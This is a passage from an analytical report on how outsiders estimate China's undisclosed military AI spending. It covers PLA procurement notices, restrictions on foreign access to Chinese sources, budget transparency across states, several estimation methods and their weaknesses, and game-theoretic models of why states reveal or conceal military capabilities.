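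The PLA's requests can be very frank for this reason. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They include requests for tools to find American ships and submarines, to generate and detect deepfakes, and to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The researchers, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), think the detail was meant to attract commercial firms outside the traditional arms industry. Many American budget lines for comparable projects give much less detail about their purpose.

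But the notices cover only part of what the PLA buys. They don't include classified requests, and Probasco and colleagues found no notices for a major weapon system. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes and experiments. A reader could learn a good deal from them about what PLA engineers were trying out in those two years, but very little about what the PLA was buying in large numbers.

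Award notices also give prices, though not for every contract. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 AI-related awards from the same two years. The 2,090 that included a value totalled $535.5 million. This is roughly $270 million a year, or about a tenth of 1 per cent of the official defence budget. The total covers small public contracts, not China's whole military AI budget, and McFaul and colleagues warn that it almost certainly understates what the PLA buys.

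The dataset is not much better as a measure of growth. It has a gap in early 2023, so the researchers compared May to December of that year with the same months of 2024. The number of awards rose from 1,039 to 1,249, an increase of 20 per cent (the researchers report 16), and their value rose by 12.5 per cent. The notices alone don't show whether these increases came from more buying or more publishing.

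Contracts for other things can also include AI purchases, as they can in the United States. In late 2022 a PLA signals intelligence unit in Nanjing awarded a 2.56 million yuan construction contract whose required deliverables included four Nvidia workstations, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. An analyst who sorted contracts by title would have missed the workstations. The records also don't show whether hardware under export controls ever reached the PLA.

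Chinese authorities treat some of this material as sensitive even inside China. In March 2024 the military announced on the procurement website that a tendering company had broken the rules by forwarding large numbers of procurement notices through WeChat and email, and by keeping classified documents on ordinary computers (Global Times, 2024).

### Restrictions on foreign access

Foreigners have found it harder to reach Chinese sources since about 2022. *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026) gives the most systematic account. In 2022 and 2023, foreign users lost access to the company database Qichacha, the financial data service Wind, and parts of CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic papers. The Standard used Qichacha as its source for the AI fund's registration, so these restrictions affect the kind of record outsiders need to trace state money.

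Official websites began to block foreign visitors in the same period, a practice known as geo-blocking. Anhui province has done so consistently since October 2022 and the Supreme People's Court since September 2023. The National People's Congress, which receives the annual budget report, blocked foreign visitors for three days in May 2024. Jiangxi province blocked foreign access to its provincial sites in early 2025 and later restored it. By February 2026, the requests that Probasco and colleagues had studied were no longer online.

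Brussee tested all 13,508 Chinese government websites in November 2025, using home internet connections in 14 places. About 91 per cent of the sites loaded from Shanghai, but fewer than half loaded from most foreign countries. Only about 8 per cent clearly refused foreign visitors, though Brussee thinks the true share could be up to about 10.5 per cent. Most other failures were time-outs, which were concentrated in places far from China's main internet gateways. Poor connections explain that pattern better than a policy of secrecy.

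The Chinese government has given reasons for some of these controls. In 2022 the State Council told officials to prevent state secrets from leaking through "data aggregation", in which many harmless facts are combined into a sensitive one. A 2018 analysis on the state secrets agency's website had made the same argument, referring to foreign intelligence services and to Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources. China's internet regulator cited a cybersecurity review in the case of CNKI. One local website in Zhejiang showed foreign visitors a message saying they had been blocked because of a suspected attack, even when they had never visited before.

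The aggregation argument is serious, because 9,000 notices together reveal what the PLA worries about, even though a notice for four workstations reveals almost nothing. But it doesn't justify withholding a yearly total for military AI, since a single figure would give an analyst nothing to combine. Brussee cautions that no public Chinese policy mentions geo-blocking, so the link between these arguments and the blocked websites is circumstantial. He thinks local officials probably acted on their own, because their superiors punish them for leaks and don't reward them for keeping their websites accessible from abroad.

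Foreign research may have prompted some of the restrictions. CSET's *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid* cites a Wall Street Journal report that American think-tank studies had alarmed Beijing and were part of the reason it limited access to databases. CSET, which had used CNKI in its work, was among the think tanks named. *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China*, from the Berlin institute MERICS, treats geopolitical tension as a main cause. If this is right, publishing good open-source research on Chinese military AI makes later research harder to do.

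### How other states compare

China does not break any general rule by publishing so little. SIPRI found no universal obligation for states to publish a breakdown of their military spending, and no standard for how to do it. States report to the United Nations voluntarily.

States publish their military budgets in varying detail. Germany's military budget plan ran to 166 pages when SIPRI examined it, with entries for transport aircraft and for payments to religious communities that minister to soldiers. South Africa published a budget, a revised budget and a report of actual spending, each divided into eight programmes. Malaysia used broad categories, some of them unclear, such as "grants and fixed charges". Afghanistan used three categories and did not assign 23 per cent of its military spending to any of them. Kazakhstan, like China, gave only a total.

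A detailed defence budget may not contain a figure for AI. The eight programmes in South Africa's defence budget follow the branches and functions of its armed forces, so AI spending would be spread among them. Governments are more likely to give an AI figure when they create an agency or programme for it, because ministers then have something to announce. France, for example, set up AMIAD, an agency for AI in defence, in 2024. The table compares five states with China, and the dates show when each government gave its figure.

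| State | Detail in the defence budget | Official figure for military AI | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Detailed | About €2 billion (2024) | Multi-year, 2024 to 2030; about €300 million a year |
| United Kingdom | Detailed | More than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" (2025) | Multi-year |
| India | Detailed | 1 billion rupees, about $12 million, set aside for AI projects (2022) | Annual |
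| South Africa | Eight programmes with subdivisions | No AI programme | None |
| Kazakhstan | One total | None in the budget | None |
| China | One total | None in the budget | None |

The figures in the table are not comparable. The British figure is for a single network that connects sensors to weapons, and it includes much besides AI. The French figure is a seven-year allocation. The Indian figure is for one year and covers only money earmarked for AI projects.

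The European Union's figures are even harder to use as a guide to military AI spending. Its ReArm Europe plan aims to raise defence spending by an estimated €800 billion by April 2029, according to Oxford Analytica. About €650 billion of this depends on all member states making full use of an option to exceed the EU's deficit limits, which only 16 had requested. The other €150 billion consists of loans. AI falls within one of the plan's seven priority areas and has no separate amount, so the €800 billion is an upper estimate of all new defence spending.

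### Do democracies disclose and autocracies hide?

The common claim that democracies disclose more than authoritarian states is largely correct for military budgets in general. In SIPRI's comparison of 2021 data, all high-performing democracies published some breakdown of their military spending, against 52 per cent of hybrid regimes and 19 per cent of authoritarian ones. That gap is too wide to be explained by how regimes were classified. Some authoritarian states did publish a breakdown, however, and SIPRI's threshold was low enough that Afghanistan's three spending categories counted as one.

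The claim that democracies disclose more is much weaker for AI. The United States publishes an enormous amount but still has no reliable total. South Africa, a democracy, has one of the most transparent military budgets SIPRI examined, but readers can't find AI in it. China hides nearly everything about its defence budget, yet it published thousands of requests describing the military AI it wanted. Whom a government needs to persuade may predict disclosure better than its type of regime does. Democracies publish more budgets because legislatures that control money demand them. Armies that want new suppliers have to describe what they need, whatever the political system.

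Other states, including democracies, also restrict foreign access. Brussee notes that the United States has blocked visitors from mainland China and Hong Kong from a range of government and military websites. Russia has blocked foreigners from many of its own since 2022. The American restrictions matter less to a Chinese planner because so much of the American budget is available elsewhere, and Chinese state media can quote it directly. China Daily's *Defense budget pegged at 1.91t yuan, up 7%*, a report on China's own 2026 defence budget, cited the US defence authorisation act as evidence that a large proportion of American military funding would go to efforts aimed at China.

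## How outsiders estimate undisclosed AI spending

China publishes no total for its military AI spending, so foreign planners have to estimate it. Analysts start from contracts, the whole defence budget, company accounts, or chips and data centres. Their results differ enormously, partly because each method counts different money, so two very different figures could both be right. One estimate based on contracts puts the PLA's purchases of AI equipment at about $1.6 billion a year, while forecasts of Chinese technology companies' capital spending in 2026 are more than eighty times as large.

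### Contracts

The most widely quoted estimate of Chinese military AI spending is now five years old. It comes from *Harnessed Lightning*, a CSET report for which Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) collected 66,207 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. Of these, 21,086 announced equipment contracts, including software contracts, and 18,354 of those awards were public.

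The researchers searched the names of the public contracts for 14 terms, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", and found 523 matches. Many had nothing to do with AI. The Chinese word for "learning", for example, matched contracts for military education as well as machine learning. Removing 180 contracts left 343, or 1.9 per cent of the public awards.

They then applied this share to the defence budget. At the 2017 share of 41 per cent, equipment would take about $86 billion of China's official 2021 budget of $209 billion, and the AI share of that is:

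$209 billion × 41% × (343 ÷ 18,354) ≈ $1.6 billion

The main weakness is that the estimate applies a share of the number of contracts, 1.9 per cent, to a sum of money, $86 billion. This works only if AI contracts are about as large, on average, as other contracts. The 205 AI contracts that gave a price averaged about $240,000, or about $49 million in total. If the other 138 were of similar size, all 343 were worth about $82 million over eight months, or $123 million a year. More than 90 per cent of the $1.6 billion is therefore for purchases that the researchers did not see. The same method would give about $0.8 billion if AI contracts were on average half as large as others, and a little over $3.1 billion if they were twice as large.

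The result also depends on whose contracts are in the sample. The PLA's service branches, which buy the equipment that troops use, awarded only 3,726 of the 18,354 public contracts. State-owned defence companies and military research institutes awarded most of the others. About 5 per cent of the service branches' contracts were for AI. Applying that share to the $86 billion gives $4.3 billion, and 5 per cent is not obviously a worse choice than 1.9 per cent.

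Secret contracts add more uncertainty. About 12 per cent of the awards in the sample were confidential or secret, and Fedasiuk and colleagues left them out of the AI count. If AI's share of these awards were 3.7 per cent, twice its share of the others, its share of all awards would rise from 1.9 to 2.1 per cent, and the spending estimate would rise from $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion.

That change is small, but it assumes that secret contracts are no larger than public ones. The researchers thought the PLA's most expensive AI projects were probably classified. If AI's share of spending is twice as high in secret contracts as in public ones, and secret contracts account for a fraction q of equipment spending, the estimate becomes $1.6 billion × (1 + q). That gives $2.4 billion if half the spending is secret and nearly $3.2 billion if almost all of it is. The 12 per cent is also only a share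 of the awards that left some record, and nobody outside China knows how many left none.

Fedasiuk and colleagues took their higher figure, $2.7 billion, from an earlier CSET analysis, which estimated that China spent at most that much on defence-related AI research in 2018, "and possibly much less". The two figures are not really ends of one range, because the lower one, scaled up from contracts, covers equipment, while the higher one is a limit on research spending in a different year. Spending on equipment and research together could be more than $2.7 billion.

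In its summary of the report, CSET called the PLA's investment in AI "roughly equivalent to that of the U.S. military". The comparison depends heavily on what counts as AI. The report put American military spending in 2020 at $800 million to $1.3 billion for AI, with another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. The PLA was spending about twice the American figure for AI alone, but probably less than the combined American total of $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion. More than a third of the Chinese contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, so a fair comparison has to include at least some of the American spending on such vehicles.

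All these figures describe 2020, before armed forces had today's language models. Newspapers were still quoting the $1.6 billion figure in December 2026. Applying the 2020 share to the 2026 defence budget gives about $2.1 billion, but the increase reflects only the growth of the budget.

CSET has since collected much more material, including the 2,857 award notices and more than 9,000 requests for bids from 2023 and 2024, but has not used it to estimate a new total. That would require knowing AI's share of all comparable contracts, but McFaul and colleagues describe their notices as only a small fraction of Chinese military procurement documents and warn that the set is not representative. A new estimate would also require a more recent figure for equipment spending than the one from 2017.

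The rise from 343 contracts to 2,857 does not measure growth, because the newer set covers most of two years and the older one covered eight months. For the newer set, the researchers also used language models, not just keywords, to find AI contracts, and they included purchases such as virtual reality and data systems.

Requests for bids are even harder to convert into spending estimates. The PLA may never buy what it requested, and if a request did lead to one of the 2,857 awards, adding the two sets would count the project twice. Probasco and colleagues did not sort the requests by military task because some were vague and others covered several tasks.

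McFaul and colleagues describe another reason why public notices may be a poor guide to total spending. A company that does well on a small public contract can go on to win contracts by invitation or without competition, which the PLA need not announce. Public notices may therefore include the cheap early stage of a project but miss the expensive later one, so they would understate spending most on successful projects.

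### Whole defence budgets

Other analysts start from China's official defence budget. They add military spending from outside that budget, known as off-budget spending, and convert the total from yuan to dollars. The table shows the 2024 calculation from *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham, 2024). The calculation leaves out nuclear weapons, space and intelligence.

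| Item | Billion yuan | Billion dollars at the market rate | Billion dollars adjusted for purchasing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official defence budget | 1,670.0 | 232.0 | 321.0 |
| People's Armed Police | 183.7 | 25.5 | 30.9 |
| Coast Guard | 19.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Defence construction | 5.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Pensions and support for military families | 267.2 | 37.1 | 79.2 |
| Additional defence research | 250.5 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
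| Total | 2,396 | 333 | 471 |

Some of the off-budget figures come from published Chinese accounts. Others, including those for the coast guard and additional research, are estimates. The research spending is the most relevant to AI because it may well include some AI work, but nobody can say how much.

Analysts adjust for purchasing power because many things are cheaper in China. The Heritage Foundation's *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget* argues that a simple conversion into dollars ignores these lower prices and distorts the picture of military investment. For example, a Chinese sergeant earns about 7,300 yuan a month, or $1,014 at the market rate, while an American sergeant of similar rank earns about $2,730. Converting the Chinese defence budget at the market rate therefore understates the number of soldiers it pays for.

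But adjusting for local prices can go badly wrong if analysts use one rate for everything. In 2017 a dollar bought 6.8 yuan on the currency market. The World Bank's price survey that year found that, averaged over the whole economy, 4.2 yuan bought as much in China as a dollar did in the United States. For machinery and equipment the figure was 9.3 yuan, because China imported many advanced components and paid heavily to develop its own. A Chinese purchase of 100 million yuan is worth $14.7 million at the market rate, $23.8 million at the whole-economy rate and $10.8 million at the equipment rate, which is less than half the whole-economy figure.

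It is not clear which exchange rate suits AI, since AI projects pay for both engineers, who are cheaper in China, and advanced chips, which are not. Even a careful adjustment involves guesses about which rate to use. Fravel and colleagues converted the additional defence research at the market rate, so purchasing power made no difference to that item. They converted the price of weapons at the World Bank's rate for equipment, although a rate for machinery in general may not suit warships from China's very large shipyards. Their total does not depend much on the year of the World Bank's price survey, rising only from $471 billion to $474 billion when the bank published prices from 2021.

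Outside estimates of China's total defence spending vary widely. ChinaPower gives 2024 figures from SIPRI and the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank. *DOD estimates actual Chinese military spending between $330B and $450B* (Bertuca, 2024) reports the Pentagon's range. The highest figure, by Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, appears in The Bulwark's *China's Getting Ready to Throw Its Weight Around*.

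| Estimate | Year | Total | Amount above the official budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIPRI | 2024 | $314 billion | 36% |
| International Institute for Strategic Studies | 2024 | $325 billion | 41% |
| Pentagon | Published in 2024 | $330 billion to $450 billion | 40% to 90% |
| Fravel and colleagues | 2024 | $471 billion | 103% |
| Eaglen | 2022 | $711 billion | 209% |

In 2002 the Pentagon thought that China might be spending four times its official defence budget, according to ChinaPower. By 2025 the Pentagon's upper estimate was 63 per cent above the official budget, down from 90 per cent a year earlier.

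Fravel and colleagues think estimates of China's military spending near $700 billion are wrong for two reasons. The estimates apply the rate for the whole economy to weapons, and they add off-budget items for China but not for the United States. For example, a 2020 Heritage Foundation study excluded research from the American total but included it in the Chinese one. Counting pensions also makes a large difference, since the US Department of Veterans Affairs alone had a budget of $369 billion in 2024. When Fravel and colleagues include similar items for both countries, they put American spending at $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion and Chinese spending at 36 to 38 per cent of that. They add that China has fewer modern combat aircraft, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers than a country spending $700 billion a year should have.

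In December 2026 the Long Term Strategy Group, a defence consultancy in Washington, estimated that the PLA spent $158 billion on equipment alone in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *China overtakes US in spending on defense procurement* reports that, by the consultancy's figures, China first moved ahead in 2022, by $3 billion.

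The consultancy's founder, Jackie Deal, said that the study reached this figure by estimating what the United States would have to pay for systems comparable to China's, according to *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* (2026). An analyst using such a method lists what the PLA has acquired, finds an American equivalent for each item and adds up the American prices. This avoids the secrecy of the Chinese budget and, because it does not convert yuan into dollars, the choice of exchange rate.

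However, this method values Chinese equipment at American prices, so it does not measure what China spent. If a Chinese shipyard builds a frigate for $400 million and a comparable American frigate costs $1 billion, the estimate is $1 billion. If delays then raise the American price to $1.2 billion, the estimate of China's spending rises even though China has not paid or built any more. The estimate also depends on which American system the analyst considers comparable, and it will be too high if the Chinese system is worse than its supposed equivalent.

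A rough check suggests that $158 billion is on the high side. If equipment still took 41 per cent of the official budget in 2024, it cost about 685 billion yuan, or $95 billion at the market rate, $74 billion at the World Bank's 2017 rate for equipment and $163 billion at its rate for the whole economy. The consultancy's figure is close to the last amount, which uses the rate that Fravel and colleagues consider wrong for weapons. Off-budget purchases could explain some of the difference. China's lead is less than 4 per cent of the estimate, so a small pricing error would reverse the ranking.

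News coverage of the estimate also quoted Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint. Swaine called threat inflation "a major problem" in assessing China's military, but he wrote that in 2022 and was not responding to this study. Deal rejected the criticism by pointing out that the study did not convert currencies. This addresses the objection about exchange rates but not whether the Chinese and American systems are comparable.

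Even with an accurate defence total, estimating AI spending requires knowing AI's share of it. The CSET share from 2020 works out at about 0.77 per cent of the whole defence budget. Applied to the totals above, it gives $1.8 billion for the official 2024 budget, $2.4 billion for SIPRI's estimate and $5.4 billion for Eaglen's. This threefold range reflects only the disagreement about the defence total and excludes any uncertainty about the AI share.

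### Company accounts

An analyst can estimate private investment by choosing a group of companies, adding up the capital spending they report, forecasting the rest of the year and estimating the spending of companies that publish no accounts. In September 2026 Rhodium Group, an American research firm, forecast capital spending of 932 billion yuan (about $138 billion) by 13 Chinese firms. It estimated China's build-out of AI infrastructure at 15 to 20 per cent of the American level.

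The credit-rating agency Moody's reached a similar result. Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms' AI spending to trail US peers* (2026) reports that Moody's expects capital spending by China's leading technology companies to rise from about $65 billion in 2025 to between $140 billion and $165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027. Moody's expects the six largest American cloud companies to spend more than $785 billion in 2026. On those figures, China's companies would spend 18 to 21 per cent as much as the American companies. Both firms probably used many of the same company reports, so their agreement is encouraging but not independent confirmation.

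Estimates can vary greatly depending on which companies they cover. Bank of America's analysts estimated that AI capital spending in all of China might reach 700 billion yuan ($98 billion) in 2025, according to *China's slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* in The Daily Star. That is one and a half times Moody's figure for the same year, even though Moody's counted all capital spending by the leading companies, not just spending on AI.

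Private companies' spending is harder to estimate. ByteDance, TikTok's creator, is private and does not have to publish accounts as listed companies do. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* says that Moody's relied on a Bloomberg report that ByteDance planned to spend up to $70 billion in 2026. That is about 470 billion yuan, or half of Rhodium's forecast for all 13 firms. A large part of an estimate may therefore rest on one news report of planned spending, even if the estimate seems to come from company accounts.

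Quarterly reports are more reliable but difficult to project forward. In the quarter ending in June 2026, Alibaba reported capital spending of 67.7 billion yuan, Tencent 52.8 billion and Baidu 11.4 billion. At that pace, the three would spend about 528 billion yuan in a year. With ByteDance's reported maximum, four companies would spend about 1 trillion yuan, more than Rhodium expected from 13 companies. Perhaps ByteDance will spend much less than $70 billion, or the June quarter was unusually high, since a large delivery of chips can distort a single quarter. Alibaba's spending in those three months was more than half its total for the previous financial year, which was 126 billion yuan according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies.

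Some of this spending may not be for AI. BOFIT says that Alibaba's increase went largely to cloud computing and data centres, but the rest may have gone to warehouses and offices, and a data centre can run an online shop as well as an AI model. Capital spending can also understate AI investment, because it leaves out engineers' salaries and much of the cost of renting computers. A company that rents its chips may therefore appear to invest very little in AI.

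The gap between China and the United States is also much smaller in data-centre capacity than in investment. According to BOFIT, Rhodium estimated that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese ones in 2025. But at the end of that year American data centres had a capacity of 52 gigawatts and Chinese ones 28, according to International Energy Agency figures in Crowdfund Insider. The ratios differ because capacity includes everything built in earlier years, much of it for ordinary computing, while recent investment includes many expensive AI chips. A Chinese planner who looked only at investment might therefore think the United States was further ahead than would one who looked only at capacity.

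Spending also doesn't measure how easily a country could expand. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that China's protected home market and vast production capacity give it structural advantages that the United States could match only in a coalition with its allies. If that is right, this year's capital spending understates what Chinese companies could build once they had enough good chips.

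### Chips and data centres

Analysts can also estimate the equipment itself instead of relying on accounts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, did this for Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. In *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the site has 170 megawatts of power for computers, a capital cost of $6.4 billion, and computing capacity equal to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

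Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a site's cooling equipment is a clue to how much computing the site can support. Epoch AI identifies this equipment in satellite images and uses a model of it to estimate the site's power, and from that how many chips the site can run. It also draws on what the company has disclosed and what is known about the supply and efficiency of chips. Analysts convert those chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak number of operations per second by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains.

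An error early in this calculation affects everything after it. If the cooling model overstated the power by a quarter, for example, the corrected figures would be 136 megawatts, about 65,000 H100-equivalents and $5.1 billion. The published cost is about $38 million per megawatt both for the site today and for Epoch AI's 2028 projection, so the cost seems to be derived from the power estimate rather than a separate check on it. The mix of chips is also uncertain, because Epoch AI thinks Huawei uses two models of its Ascend chip and satellite images cannot show how many there are of each.

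Computing capacity does not always grow as fast as cost. Epoch AI expects the Huawei site's power and cost to roughly double by early 2028, but its computing capacity to grow by only about 74 per cent, to 141,000 H100-equivalents. A rival who knew only that the cost had doubled would overestimate how much capacity Huawei had gained.

Peak performance also overstates how much work Chinese chips can do. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the chips' software as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips where they can get them. Two sites with the same number of H100-equivalents may therefore produce quite different amounts of useful work.

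Analysts can also check such estimates against the supply of parts. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing from each unit of it. Together, these figures put Huawei's output at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as its whole domestic supply, it would reach only about 11 per cent. The conclusion that Nvidia will be ahead is therefore fairly robust, even to large errors in estimates of smuggled memory.

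This conclusion covers only Huawei's output, not all the chips in China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that smugglers had taken some computers with the company's AI chips into China. An estimate of Huawei's production leaves out these chips, and satellite images cannot identify them if they are in an ordinary building.

Epoch AI also estimated that Huawei's Horinger site has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Whether a site of that size matters depends on how much computing a strong model needs. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the computing used to train its Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the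 Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

Kaplan thinks better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in what models can do. This suggests why outsiders might overestimate how much computing a developer used. They may assume that a much better model took much more computing when the improvement came from the algorithms.

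His figure allows a rough estimate of how long a large training run would take at Horinger. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision developers commonly use for training. If Huawei's chips worked as well as 81,000 H100s and ran at 40 per cent of their peak, they would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days, or about 71 days at 20 per cent. Huawei may never use the whole site for one model, and weak software could make such a run much harder. But a data centre with 7 per cent of the largest site's capacity may be large enough to train a very good model. Larger sites still have an advantage, since developers also need computing for experiments and to serve users. Kaplan himself calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

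### From spending to military capability

Planners want to know what a rival's forces could do, and contracts are the most useful source for that because they describe the tasks a purchase is meant for. In November 2020, for example, a unit of the PLA's Strategic Support Force ordered a "multilingual intelligent text processing system" from a company in Nanjing. The company's website advertised speech recognition that could translate foreign languages into Chinese with 80 per cent accuracy, and its products used Nvidia processors. Fedasiuk and colleagues could identify a buyer, a supplier, a purpose and a dependence on American hardware from this one purchase, none of which the price would have revealed.

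But the notice doesn't show whether the system worked or anyone used it. The 80 per cent figure is a seller's claim, and "intelligent" may mean very little. Nearly all the vehicle contracts in the 2020 sample used the word, and the researchers could not tell how much machine learning, if any, the vehicles used.

Estimates of a state's whole defence budget help show how large a force it can maintain and how quickly it is buying new equipment. They are a poor guide to how well armed it is at a given moment, because a force uses weapons bought over many years. The Long Term Strategy Group warned that on current trends American forces would face a better-armed opponent. A $6 billion lead in one year's purchases is weak evidence for that, particularly when SIPRI puts total American military spending in 2025 at $954 billion and China's at $336 billion. Fravel and colleagues could at least check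 their total against the number of ships and aircraft, but analysts have no such count for military software.

Company accounts measure the commercial industry that an army could draw on. This matters in a long rivalry because a country with large cloud companies has more engineers, chips and models to put to military use. But the accounts don't show whether the army is using any of these resources. A company might spend billions of yuan on computers that recommend videos, while an army adapts a freely available language model for a few million.

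Data centres are better evidence of an upper limit. If analysts have found all of a country's large sites, they can estimate how many big models it could train in a year, though Kaplan's statement suggests that such limits are less restrictive than outsiders have assumed. The images don't show what the computers are doing. Those at Horinger might be training a model for the PLA or answering customers' questions, and they would need the same cooling for both. Much military AI does not need such a site. A drone that recognises targets runs its software on a small onboard chip, and its developers may have trained that software on a few rented machines.

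## Announcements, secrecy and leaks as signals to rivals

Foreign analysts find cooling equipment and company accounts useful partly because neither was produced to impress them. But a state chooses what to announce and when, so a planner who reads that a rival will soon have thousands of drones has to ask both whether it is true and why the rival wants her to know it.

### Why states reveal, hide and exaggerate

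The usual reason to reveal a weapon is that a secret one can't deter anybody. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, illustrate this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if the United States attacks, but keeps it secret. Disclosure would not have made that machine less effective, but it would weaken some real capabilities. In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and kept this secret because the Soviet navy could respond by making its submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually told the Soviets, and the United States needed years to recover some of its lost tracking ability.

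Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that states in a long peacetime competition have more reason to signal secret military capabilities than most earlier scholars thought. A state is most likely to reveal a capability when it has, or could develop, another way of doing the same job and expects its rival to respond slowly. In 1983, for example, the United States published radio intercepts to show that the Soviet Union was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The Americans had other ways to listen, and the Soviets would have found it expensive to change their air defence procedures. By contrast, the United States allegedly hid CANOPY WING, an electronic warfare programme meant to disrupt Soviet command systems, because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily.

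These conditions suggest that the case for secrecy varies between parts of an AI programme. If a tool exploits a flaw in a rival's radar software, the rival could defeat it with a single update, so the tool's owner has a strong reason to hide it. The buyer of ten thousand drones has less reason to hide the purchase, since a rival can't make them all useless overnight, though the buyer may still want to hide how they communicate. Another danger is that rivals will copy a system. The U.S. Air Force's *Hicks Outlines Plan Tied to Strategic Competition With China* reports that Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy defence secretary, called China "talented fast followers" because of its theft of designs and its industrial capacity.

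Secrecy has drawbacks for the state that keeps it. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, points out that forces may use a secret weapon badly because they have never practised with it in realistic conditions. Even in classified war games, many players may learn nothing about a secret system and have to trust that it exists and will work. Green and Long report that one American wargamer called such systems "magic pixie dust".

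Holmes also thinks a state can often reveal a capability while hiding its details. For example, it can show that its missile can hit ships at a certain distance but keep the technical data secret. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, described American policy in similar terms in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage."

Besides signalling to rivals, an announcement may reassure allies, persuade a legislature to provide money or attract suppliers. Sometimes a state wants its rival to spend more. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, describes revealing part of a capability so that competitors waste resources defending against something they only partly understand. A state that discloses for this reason is trying to provoke a reaction, so disclosure may not calm a race.

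Exaggerating military strength works when nobody can check the claim, as Khrushchev found when he overstated Soviet missile strength in the late 1950s. A state can also exaggerate without saying anything false. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of Soviet warships, which carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck, with American ships that kept missiles inside the hull. The Soviet ships looked more powerful, but the American ones were better. Appearance is an even worse guide to the strength of military AI, because most of it is software. A state that exaggerates risks having its rival believe the claim and arm against it.

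### Doubt as a substitute for weapons

A state may also want its rivals to be unsure. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power that has advanced weapons and a small power that might acquire them. The small power decides whether to invest in the weapons, and the investment may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes, and the big power decides whether to attack. The big power's leader may be a dove, who doesn't want to attack; a hawk, who attacks whether or not the small power is armed; or an opportunist, who attacks if he knows the small power is unarmed but is normally deterred if he knows it is armed.

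Openness can encourage arming, as an invented example shows. Suppose the small power loses 10 if attacked while unarmed and 6 if attacked while armed, and a weapons programme costs 1 and works half the time. If inspectors reveal everything, the big power might have a 60 per cent chance of attacking an unarmed state and a 10 per cent chance of attacking an armed one. A successful programme then cuts the expected loss from 6 (60 per cent of 10) to 0.6 (10 per cent of 6), a gain of 5.4. Only half of programmes succeed, so the average gain is 2.7. The small power arms because this is more than the programme's cost of 1.

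Without inspections, the big power can't tell whether the programme succeeded, so success doesn't change the chance of an attack. The weapons reduce the small power's losses by 4, but only if an attack comes. The programme is worth half of that 4, multiplied by the chance of an attack, so it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 50 per cent. The big power's uncertainty helps deter an attack. However, the small power must arm at least some of the time, because an opportunistic big power would attack if it knew that the small power never armed.

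Baliga and Sjöström find that the value of inspections depends on the cost of arming. If weapons are expensive enough, the small power won't arm even when inspectors reveal everything, so the big power has nothing to gain from ambiguity. If weapons are very cheap, the small power will probably arm anyway, and opportunistic big-power leaders would like to know whether it has. At intermediate costs, every type of big-power leader is better off without inspections.

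An armed state can have a good reason to stay silent about its weapons. In simpler models the strong reveal their strength, so everyone takes silence as a sign of weakness. Baliga and Sjöström avoid this result by adding a small chance that the small power's leader is "crazy", for example because he might share weapons with terrorists. Inspectors can count weapons but can't identify such a leader. If a state unexpectedly reveals its weapons, the big power may conclude that its leader is crazy and attack. A planner should therefore not assume that a government which publishes no AI total has little to show.

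*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In its model, peace prevails when military investment is perfectly transparent, because the threat of preventive war deters any investment that would sharply shift the balance of power. When investment is hidden, states are tempted to arm in secret, and their rivals may attack without conclusive evidence that they are arming.

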